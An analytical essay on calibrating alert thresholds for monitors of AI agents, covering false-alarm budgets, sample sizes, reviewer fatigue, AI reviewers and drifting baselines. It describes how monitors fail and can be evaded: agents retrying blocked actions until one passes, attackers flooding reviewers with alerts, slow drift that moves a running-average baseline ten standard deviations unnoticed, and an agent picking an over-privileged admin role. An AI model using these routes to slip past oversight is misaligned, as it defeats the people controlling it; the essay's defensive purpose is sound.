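The budget rule comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. It caps the false-alarm rate at the highest tolerable level, α, and maximizes the number of unacceptable actions caught within that limit. For a given monitor, that means using the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α.

This rule doesn't require error costs or probabilities. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) points out that the scores can be on any scale, as long as a higher score means a case is more likely to belong to the group the classifier is meant to detect.

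A company can calculate the budget from how many alerts its reviewers can handle. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each alert can handle 192 in an eight-hour day. If the monitor checks 100,000 acceptable actions a day, α is about 0.19%. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the company would need five reviewers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also argue that review capacity should determine the budget. They add that because misuse is rare, a limit on false alarms is in practice a limit on all alerts.

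The cost rule suits decisions that software can handle at any volume, such as whether to pass an action to a slower model, if someone can put a plausible price on the harms. The budget rule suits a team of fixed size, or a company that can't estimate its base rate.

A budget based on the size of the review team doesn't account for the size of the danger. But every budget implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, which a company can calculate and question. In the bell-curve example, a 1% false-alarm rate is the best choice only if a miss costs about 700 times as much as a false alarm. If the company thinks the true figure is 7,000, it should hire more reviewers. The manager of the review team can say how many alerts the team can handle, but whoever is responsible for the harm should see the resulting miss rate and have the power to pay for more reviews.

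### Certifying a threshold from past cases

A threshold set so that 5% of a sample of acceptable cases exceed it has only about an even chance of meeting a 5% budget, because the sample rate is as likely to be too low as too high. Tong and colleagues tested this method with the same two bell curves. They drew 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases split about evenly between the two groups, and set a threshold from each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

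Their solution leaves a margin for bad luck:

1. Take n acceptable cases that played no part in training the monitor, score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Consider the kth lowest score as a threshold. It is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal threshold, the one that exactly a share α of all acceptable cases would exceed.
3. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of falling below the ideal, so the chance of that is Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.
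4. Pick the smallest k for which this chance is at most δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the budget.

The safest choice is the highest score in the sample. That is too low only if all n scores fall below the ideal threshold, which has a probability of (1 − α)^n. If even that is more than δ, the method can't certify any threshold. The sample therefore needs at least this many cases:

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

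*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this minimum applies only to the held-out acceptable cases, and not to the data for training the monitor.

Split-conformal calibration, a less demanding method, sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A new case is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among the old scores, so the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. The company has only one sample, though, and the rate for that sample may be higher. With 19 cases and a 5% budget, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers both kinds of guarantee.

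| Target false-alarm rate | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for a guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

These are the smallest samples that allow any threshold, and they produce a very strict one. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest score, which on average only 1 new case in 60 would exceed. The monitor therefore uses a third of its 5% budget and misses more than it has to. Larger samples let it use more of that budget. With 100 cases, Gao could use the second-highest score, and with 372 the twelfth-highest.

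Mislabelling also affects the threshold. If someone marks an unacceptable case as acceptable, its high score pushes the threshold up. With the smallest possible sample, one such case can set the threshold by itself. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes a correction that lowers the threshold to allow for known rates of mislabelling.

### Too few cases of each new task

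Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample, and the confidence guarantee also requires the cases to be independent. Three hundred actions from one long task aren't 300 independent cases, since whatever makes one look suspicious probably affects the others.

Suppose a company's agents have handled 50 new kinds of task in a year, with ten acceptable tasks of each kind. Those 500 cases are enough to certify a 1% false-alarm rate for the year's mixture of tasks. But certifying even a 10% rate for a single kind takes 29 cases, and the company has only ten. Next year's tasks will also come from a different mixture, because they will include a 51st kind.

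The company could count each kind of task as one case and give it the highest score among its ten tasks. With 50 cases, it could be 95% confident that no more than 5.8% of future kinds, with ten tasks each, would exceed the highest score so far. This is closer to what the company wants to know, but it still assumes that new kinds of task are drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. A threshold set at that score would also be so high that the monitor might miss a great deal.

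Gao ran into this shortage when testing a monitor on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent uses business software through a web browser. Many runs were variations on the same template, so Gao counted each template once. That left 23 independent safe cases, too few for a 5% or a 10% budget, so the procedure certified no threshold and the monitor raised no alerts. Gao reported this as an abstention and did not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success. The monitor's area under the ROC curve was 0.87, but that measure does not show whether there are enough cases to certify a threshold.

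### An invented example with familiar and new work

Suppose 30% of an agent's acceptable actions are of a new kind, and the monitor raises false alarms on 0.4% of the familiar ones and 4% of the new ones. Out of 10,000 acceptable actions, the 7,000 familiar ones cause 28 false alarms and the 3,000 new ones cause 120. The overall false alarm rate is 1.48%, and 81% of the false alarms come from new actions.

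Suppose reviewers can handle only 40 false alarms per 10,000 actions. To compare the options, assume again that scores follow bell curves, with new acceptable actions scoring higher than familiar ones. Assume also that the monitor starts with auto mode's 17% miss rate on both new and familiar work.

| Policy | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, new | Misses, familiar | Misses, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
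| Original threshold | 28 | 120 | 17% | 17% |
| One higher threshold | 5 | 35 | 33% | 33% |
| Separate thresholds, 0.4% each | 28 | 12 | 17% | 48% |
| No threshold for new work | 28 | None | 17% | Depends on the other safeguards |

A single higher threshold meets the budget, but it doubles the misses on familiar work, where false alarms were not the problem. It also raises the share of false alarms that fall on new work, from 81% to 87%.

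Separate thresholds treat acceptable work equally, whether it is familiar or new. The cost rule also supports separate thresholds, because a given score is weaker evidence of misconduct when acceptable work often scores that high. However, with separate thresholds the monitor misses nearly half of the unacceptable actions in new work. If just over half of all unacceptable actions occur in new work, the two policies catch the same number. If the share is larger, the single threshold catches more.

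Separate thresholds also require a reliable way to tell which actions are new, and enough acceptable cases of each kind. Certifying a 0.4% rate takes at least 748 acceptable cases. Few new kinds of task will have that many, so a company could set the table's 0.4% threshold for new work but would usually be unable to certify it.

When the data are too few, the honest course is to abstain, but then something else has to protect the new work. If the monitor raises no alerts on that work, it misses every mistake in it. Having people review all 3,000 new actions would take 250 hours, compared with a little over three hours for the budgeted 40 alerts. A more practical policy is to let the agent take new actions without approval only where mistakes are reversible. If 2% of the new actions are irreversible, people would review those 60 actions plus 28 false alarms on familiar work. The total of 88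 is more than double the budget, but 60 of those reviews go to the actions that could do lasting damage.

In Gao's test with four groups of tasks, one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. These figures come from only two false alarms, so they are weak evidence about Slack. But Gao is right that a budget for the average false-alarm rate doesn't limit the rate in any one group.

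### A good ranking with no usable threshold

That test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. A small open-weight agent attempted each case ten times. Just after the agent read the planted instruction, monitors predicted whether the agent would carry it out, some of them by reading the agent's activations.

One monitor ranked single attempts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Gao then set a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, but at that threshold the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once.

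With an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, a randomly chosen safe attempt still outscores a randomly chosen unsafe one 8% of the time. At worst, the same 8% of safe attempts outscore every unsafe one, and then any threshold that flags only 5% of safe attempts catches nothing. Grouping attempts by case made the problem harder, because a false alarm depended on the highest score among a case's safe attempts, and each case had up to ten. With 100 cases for calibration, the threshold was the second-highest of these scores, so two harmless cases with unusually high scores were enough to make it too high for unsafe attempts to reach.

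Other monitors in the same test had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. Gao set their thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 10%, but each monitor raised them on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with safe attempts, which is 19% to 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%. So the calibration sample was large enough, but it didn't resemble the test cases. Gao had deliberately used different user tasks for calibration and testing, which probably explains at least part of the mismatch. A monitor has the same problem when its agent enters an unforeseen situation.

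In Gao's audit, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm budget stayed within it in two simpler tests on single requests, so the audit doesn't show that such monitors always fail. One monitor caught 64% of high-stakes requests with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and another caught 72% of the requests that a model would later refuse, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The AgentDojo test was also small, with 38 unsafe cases, which is below Gao's own minimum of 40.

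A monitor can also become more useful while getting worse at ranking cases overall. In one exploratory run, Gao trained a monitor for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its area under the curve fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. The same approach failed for a 5% budget, where the hit rate fell from 72% to 57%.

### Scores that tie at the top

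A threshold can only separate cases with different scores. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to warn that an agent is about to fail its task. Failure isn't misconduct, but the threshold works the same way for both. They also built simplified versions that a person can inspect, in which each step moves the run to one of a limited number of states, and all runs in the same state get the same risk score.

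On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the main network's average false-alarm rate was fairly close to its 10% budget, at between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on how far ahead it had to predict. Conformal calibration limits the rate only on average, and with 718 successful runs in each sample, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.6 percentage points. But every task in the test had also appeared in training, and Huang and colleagues say that performance on unseen tasks has not been measured.

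One of the simplified designs did much worse. Huang and colleagues trained it 48 times, with between 8 and 64 states, and 25 of the monitors raised no alert on any test run at a 10% budget. Data from a similar design show why. On a benchmark of web tasks, the team had 136 successful runs for calibration, and the budget allowed at most 12 of them to exceed the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of those runs passed through the riskiest state, so any threshold low enough for that state to raise an alert would exceed the budget. The procedure therefore set the threshold above every possible score. The neural network did not have this problem because almost every run had its own score.

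Pramod and colleagues describe the same defect in language models prompted to rate suspicion from 1 to 10. If a share φ of acceptable runs gets the highest score, any threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least φ. They call φ the saturation floor. In their tests with planted instructions, two monitors had floors of 63% and 86%, so neither could meet a 10% false-alarm budget.

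The cause was that those monitors looked for harmful intent in the messages and tool results the agent received. In the acceptable runs, the agent also received a malicious instruction but refused it, so these runs contained the same alarming text as the bad ones. When Pramod and colleagues gave the first of the two monitors the same history but asked it to rate the agent's current action instead, it caught 99.7% of the bad runs within the 10% budget, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

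Finer scores help when the ranking is good but coarse. In one set of 24 simplified monitors, Huang and colleagues reduced the number of silent monitors from 13 to 1 by allowing more states. In statistical theory, a monitor can also flag a random share of the tied cases. If 15 of 136 acceptable runs tie at the top and the budget allows flagging 12, the monitor can flag four fifths of the tied runs and keep most of its hits. With a floor of 63%, it could flag only about a sixth of the tied runs and catch at most a sixth of the bad ones.

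### One call or a whole episode

A threshold that suits one unit of review can be useless for another, because false alarms build up over a task. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this difference in agents that another agent tries to recruit. The target agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each output, a probe reads the target's activations and scores how likely the target is to leak the secret.

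Raghav first set the threshold per call, so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. In the test episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target refused throughout. About a quarter of all flagged calls were real leaks. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, that may be a good tradeoff.

The threshold is a bad one, though, if each flag stops the agent. The typical refusing episode had 23 scored calls, and 59% of these episodes contained at least one flag. That share would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered somewhat in the same episodes.

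Raghav then looked for a threshold that would flag only about one refusing episode in 20. That threshold caught just 26% of the leaking episodes, and this figure is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold set the same way on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes. A probe usually separates the examples it learned from better than new ones, so harmless episodes look safer in training than they do later. The test set contained only 51 refusing episodes, fewer than the 59 that a company would need to certify a 5% rate per episode.

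The probe also responds to disclosure more than to disobedience. In further episodes on one of the two models, it flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent read the secret, whether or not the operator allowed sharing. A company whose agents are sometimes allowed to share such secrets would get many false alarms, and this study's false-alarm rate wouldn't apply to it.

Raghav suggests using two thresholds. A low one, set per call, would send doubtful calls for a further check before they take effect, and a high one, set per episode, would halt the agent. The further check has to bring new information. When Raghav required a text-based monitor, reading the same input, to agree with the probe before halting an episode, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, one fewer than the probe alone. A person, a stronger model or a check of the drafted reply might detect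 something the probe can't.

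## Choosing a threshold when the reviewer tires

If a reviewer approves a dangerous action after an alert, the company has paid for the review and suffers the harm anyway. The less reliable the reviewer, the more suspicious an action has to be to justify an alert.

### The rule for an imperfect reviewer

Let c be the cost of a review, r the probability that the reviewer stops an unacceptable action, and C_miss the cost of letting one through. If an action has a probability p of being unacceptable, then on average:

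- staying silent costs p × C_miss
- raising an alert costs c + p × (1 − r) × C_miss

The alert is the cheaper choice when:

p > c / (r × C_miss)

Suppose stopping one dangerous action is worth 50 reviews. If the reviewer catches every dangerous action, the monitor should flag actions that have more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, that cutoff rises to 14.7%. It rises to 40% if the reviewer stops only 5%, as those testers did after 50 or more prompts.

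A poor reviewer should get fewer alerts, but this only saves the reviewer's time and doesn't prevent any harm. If an alert has a 2% chance of being real, sending it to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of real problems is worthwhile only when the harm from a miss is at least about 370 times the burden of a review. For dangers that serious, a company would usually do better to make reviews more reliable or to block the action without review.

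The rule also ignores acceptable actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the reviewer rejects a share f of acceptable actions, and each wrong rejection costs R, the cutoff becomes:

p > (c + f × R) / (r × C_miss + f × R)

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of malicious requests and 8% of harmless ones. If a wrong rejection costs five times as much as a review, the cutoff for these reviewers rises from 4.4% to 6.1%. If they refused 40% of harmless actions because the work was unfamiliar, the cutoff would be 12%. The right cutoff is least certain for new kinds of work, because nobody has measured how often reviewers refuse harmless actions in them.

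### A reviewer who gets worse with each alert

So far r has been fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls as alerts accumulate. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, including disguised dangerous commands and harmless ones that looked alarming. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

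If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. The catch rate falls to 60% by the 70th review and is 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the reviewer should see.

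| Capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan had also calculated that the lowest-loss threshold for a reviewer who never errs would send almost everything for review, but a reviewer who tires does better with fewer items to review.

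The best shares are high because two thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, so leaving any of them out was harmful. They would be much lower in ordinary work, where unacceptable actions are rare. The 83 "dangerous" actions include the 52 that only needed approval. A careful person might well have approved many of those, so the percentages overstate the harm.

Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed decline. It also depends on the order of the alerts. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so one more review at the end of the day can only help. Extra reviews do harm when harmless alerts arrive before a dangerous one and tire the reviewer. If the reviewer could take the riskiest alerts first, reviewing everything would never let more danger through than reviewing less. A company can sort the queue that way when it reviews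 actions after they happen, but not when an agent is waiting for each answer.

When sorting is impossible, each alert also makes the reviewer less likely to catch later dangerous actions. Suppose reliability has fallen to 80% and three dangerous actions will arrive while it is still falling. One extra alert now lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, which adds 0.06 expected misses. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a review, those added misses are as bad as three reviews, and the alert's own review brings the total to four. The monitor should then raise the extra alert only if the probability that the action is dangerous is at least 10%, instead of 2.5%.

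An attacker can also deliberately increase the number of alerts, a risk that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions.

### Matching cases to people

Turan credits the main ideas to two earlier systems, DeCCaF and FALCON, in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to people.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for teams that review fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. Another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly, and it can learn this even if only one analyst reviewed each past case. A solver then divides up a batch of cases to keep the expected cost of errors low without exceeding any analyst's capacity.

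Limits on workload change who should get which case. Suppose one analyst is right about 95% of money transfers and 90% of new accounts, while a colleague is right about 90% of transfers and 60% of accounts. There is one case of each kind, and each analyst has time for only one. The first analyst is better at both, but should take the account because the colleague is much weaker there. This gives an expected 1.8 correct decisions, compared with 1.55 if they swap.

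In tests on artificial bank-account applications, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. But the nine analysts were also simulated, and their error rates varied with the case but not with how many cases they had already seen.

FALCON adds the tiredness. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people who first warm up and then decline. After the peak, accuracy follows this curve, where ρ is the number of cases the person has judged, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness:

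accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))

In one example curve for a session of 200 images, the reviewer's performance starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 cases, and drops to 85% by the 75th and 72% by the 100th. FALCON learns by trial and error which images to pass to the person, based on the image and the number of cases the person has already judged. A penalty keeps the person's total workload within a set range. On four collections of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that treat people's performance as constant, however the work was divided.

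FALCON also did well with fatigue patterns it hadn't trained on, though these patterns all came from the same family of curves. The simulated people's errors depended only on their workload, so when fresh they were as good at hard images as at easy ones. The experiments show that software can exploit a known decline in accuracy, but they didn't test whether real people decline that way.

The rule for an imperfect reviewer gives a simple version of the same idea. With Turan's curve, a capacity of 50 and a miss that counts as much as 50 reviews, the cutoff would stay at 2% for the first 50 reviews, then rise to 3.3% at the 70th and 10% at the 90th. This would leave the company least protected late in the day. If the reviewer's decline is real, handing the queue to a fresh colleague would bring the cutoff back to 2%.

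### How real reviewers change during a session

Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, but even their early rate of about 17% was below the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer. Cutting a few alerts for reviewers like these would achieve little.

Experts screening for breast cancer show almost the opposite pattern. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in England. Over the course of 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected didn't measurably change, but the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

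The result doesn't rule out a small decline. Extended over 200 cases, the study's confidence interval includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer. But Turan's reviewer loses four fifths of their reliability within 40 reviews. An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that correct recalls fell by 5% and false ones by 19% over the first 100 cases. In both countries, the experts seem to have become stricter about what they reported, with little or no loss in their ability to recognise cancer.

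Pace may explain some of the difference. The English experts chose their own speed and breaks, while airport screeners often have a line of passengers waiting. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for up to an hour, instead of the usual 20 minutes. The hit rate for weapon images planted by the system held steady at low and average workloads and fell over time only when the workload was high. These screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study may understate the effect of an enforced hour.

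At another airport, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute saw their hit rate fall from 94% to 87% over half an hour. They lost seven percentage points over at least 160 images, while the reviewer in Turan's model loses 80 points over 40 reviews. The gap is much smaller when measured by time. If each review of an agent's action takes five minutes, Turan's reviewer loses 0.4 points a minute, compared with about 0.2 for the screeners. Nobody knows whether time or the number of decisions matters more for people who review agents.

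The evidence suggests that reviewers do somewhat worse under time pressure, as hospital staff also did with low-severity alarms, but it doesn't show a steep decline for everyone. A company that cut its alerts based on an assumed rate of decline could miss more harm for no benefit, so it should measure its own reviewers' performance first.

Reviewing speed alone is a poor measure of fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The English experts' average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, while the share of women they cleared rose only from about 95% to 97%. This test could easily have flagged them, although they were finding as much cancer as before. The paper also suggests watching for review times that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. That sign seems more useful because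 experience is less likely to explain it.

The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks. In the mammography data, breaks mainly restored experts' willingness to recall women for further tests, and a night off had a larger effect than 20 minutes. A rested reviewer of agents might likewise refuse more good actions at first. That may be worth accepting if the problem is that reviewers approve everything out of habit.

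### Fewer reviews for each real problem

Companies can also reduce the attention that each real problem takes by checking alerts in stages, as auto mode does. Its second stage can clear actions that the first has flagged but can't flag new ones. If the first stage flags a share h₁ of unacceptable actions and the second upholds a share h₂ of those, together they catch h₁ × h₂, which is never more than h₁. The false alarm rates multiply in the same way. Based on Anthropic's published rates, the second stage upholds about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the correct alerts.

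If 1 in 10,000 actions is unacceptable, the second stage removes about 7,800 false alarms for every real case it wrongly clears. If a perfect human reviewer handled the first stage's alerts, adding the second stage would be worthwhile unless one miss was worse than 7,800 extra reviews. A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions would have approved most of the wrongly cleared cases anyway, so for that reviewer a miss would have to be worse than about 57,000 extra reviews. The case for an automated second stage is therefore strongest where people review badly. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

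When the monitor blocks an action, a company can also return the refusal to the agent before involving a person. This works well when a safer route exists. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The monitor blocked it, and a narrower role could do the job, so nobody needed to weigh the risk. If an unusual action is the only way to finish the task, a person still has to decide whether to allow it.

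Retries also give an agent more chances to get an unacceptable action past the monitor. If the monitor missed 17% of such actions independently, an agent that kept proposing them would get one through before three refusals in a row 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts, but the calculation shows why retries need a limit.

Anthropic has removed the option to approve the worst actions in auto mode, which is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A tired user therefore can't approve the action with a careless click, but one who leaves auto mode for a single legitimate upload also loses its other checks.

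Grouping alerts that share a cause saves attention. Auto mode already treats a chain of commands as one action. But separate reviews give people several chances to notice a problem. If a bad task raises four alerts and a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of recognising the danger in each, the chance of catching it is 76%. A single review of the whole group would need the same 76% chance to do as well. It might achieve that, because the reviewer sees how the actions fit together, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did refuse more malicious requests when they could see the full log. A group can also hide one strange action among 30 routine ones, so the display should put the strange one first.

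Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. People reject plans far more often than single commands, though nobody has shown that they notice the dangerous steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes related options on agent platforms, including one from Amazon that lets a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. Once a person approves a plan, the monitor can focus on departures from it. In an unforeseen situation, the agent will often depart from its plan, so the frequent alerts will return. Asking the agent for a revised plan at the first departure would at least let one review cover the steps that follow.

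### Planted test alerts

Airports test their screeners on the job. The X-ray system projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns straight away that it was a test. This makes threats seem less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and lets the airport calculate each person's hit rate. Under European rules, screeners who score too low must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one airport.

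It is harder to establish whether the tests help people find real weapons, because real weapons are so rare. The best evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The students found more of these ordinary Ts when the researchers added 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary trials, or added a burst of trials in which Ts were common. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a T. Further experiments suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback is not essential.

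Caruso and colleagues describe a similar explanation for the earlier experiments with bursts of frequent targets. Searchers who get feedback only while targets are common use those trials to judge how common targets are in general.

However, the laboratory experiment planted enough Ts to raise the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue where 2 of every 100 alerts are real, a company would have to add about 31 planted alerts for every 100 existing ones, nearly a third more work. In Buser and colleagues' airport study, only about 2% of images were planted. That is enough to measure performance, but nobody has shown that planting so few improves the detection of real threats.

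False alarms may also be a bigger problem with agents than with letters. A student who finds a T can be sure of it, whereas a reviewer who has come to expect danger may refuse an odd but legitimate action.

Planted tests have to look real, because if reviewers learn to recognise them, their scores are a poor measure of how well they catch real threats. Screeners judged that 34% of a sample of test images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images that showed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport staff missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. That result is only loosely comparable with the 88%, but it is a reason to distrust a high score on planted images. A company could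 make its tests more realistic by using its own projects' file names and servers, with safeguards so that nothing harmful can run.

The harder problem for agents is that, in the laboratory, the benefit of planting targets depended on how closely they matched the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they got better at finding each letter according to how often the researchers had planted it. Planted alerts about deleted databases may therefore keep reviewers ready to catch real deletions but do little to help them notice a kind of misconduct that nobody has imagined.

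A company could also plant legitimate actions that look strange and count how often reviewers refuse them. This would measure f, the missing number in the rule for an imperfect reviewer. A team that receives 50 alerts a week and plants five more would need 20 weeks to plant 100 cases, and even then a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### AI reviewers

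Language models don't tire, and auto mode's monitor blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But what a model reads can change how suspicious an action must look before the model flags it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each request listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and each recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. The models could always see the customer reviews that exposed the error. The researchers varied only the explanation of how the other AI had reached its choice, from none to a detailed account of checking every requirement.

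The models were more likely to raise an alarm when given a detailed, thorough-sounding account than when given none. Misses fell from 1.4% to zero, and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, going from 2.4 to 2.7.

Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. It is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio depends on how many cases are flawed: it would be about 735 if only 2% were, and about 150,000 if 1 in 10,000 were. A change that seems acceptable in a balanced test could therefore give the people who check an AI reviewer's alarms far more false ones than they can handle in real use.

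The models differed widely. When customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations after seeing no account and 96% after seeing the most elaborate one. The rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Newer models may do better, and 19 restaurant tasks are a narrow test. The evidence of each error was plainly visible, so the study can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtler error.

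Adding the missing labels cut Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. An alert about an agent's action could likewise state which server or file each piece of evidence concerns. Auto mode avoids the problem because its monitor doesn't receive the agent's commentary, though Anthropic withheld it because it feared the opposite effect. Asking the AI reviewer for a confidence score may not help, since Qwen3-Next's reported confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected good work (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted it (94.9).

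Every copy of an AI reviewer shifts in the same direction at once, whereas human reviewers have different criteria and tire at different times. If an update makes a company's agents write longer descriptions of their work, false alarms could jump across all its projects on the same day. Before switching to the new version, the company can run the reviewer on a fixed set of acceptable cases, including unusual ones, and compare the false-alarm rates.

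## Baselines that shift over time

Normal behaviour can change after a company has set its threshold, for example when the agent is updated. A monitor that measures distance from a baseline (the record of normal behaviour) can therefore become less accurate every month, even if nobody changes the monitor.

A fixed baseline keeps producing alerts about new practices long after they have become routine. Suppose a team starts letting its agent deploy code, which the agent does 20 times a day. A baseline from before the change may cause 20 false alarms a day from then on. An adaptive baseline learns from recent behaviour, so those alerts soon stop, but it also learns bad habits. If the agent starts skipping a test before each deployment and nobody objects, deployments without the test will look normal after a few weeks.

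If behaviour were stable, as Denning assumed, a fixed baseline would stay accurate. For agents with varied work, a company needs some mixture of fixed and shifting baselines.

### Four causes of change

| Cause | Usual pattern | Record that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Sudden or gradual, often within one project | Users' requests |
| New version of the agent | All agents change on the same day | Release date |
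| Operators loosen rules to quiet alerts | Fewer alerts, with no change in the agent | History of rule changes |
| An adversary changes behaviour slowly | Gradual, with no step that stands out | Possibly none |

Loosened rules are easy to overlook because a drop in alerts looks like an improvement. They are probably common, since many Claude Code users have written rules that skip permission prompts. Ndichu and colleagues warn that when security analysts suppress alerts with blanket rules, they leave blind spots that a skilled attacker could exploit.

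Defenders often can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone why its baseline is shifting. A gradual rise in outgoing data, for example, could come from a growing project or a leak. Defenders therefore need to know how far the baseline could move without triggering an alert, whatever the cause.

### How far a running average can move

One simple adaptive baseline is a running average. If b is the baseline and x is a new observation, such as the amount of data an agent sends out during a task, the monitor updates the baseline like this:

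new b = b + 0.01 × (x − b)

Suppose a monitor accepts observations up to 3 standard deviations from its baseline, and each accepted observation moves the baseline 1% of the way toward that observation. An observation at the limit moves the baseline by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 standard deviations. The limit moves with it, so the next observation can be slightly further out. After 334 such steps, the baseline has moved 10 standard deviations without an alert, because each observation was within 3 standard deviations of the baseline at the time. The last observation was about 13 standard deviations from the original baseline.

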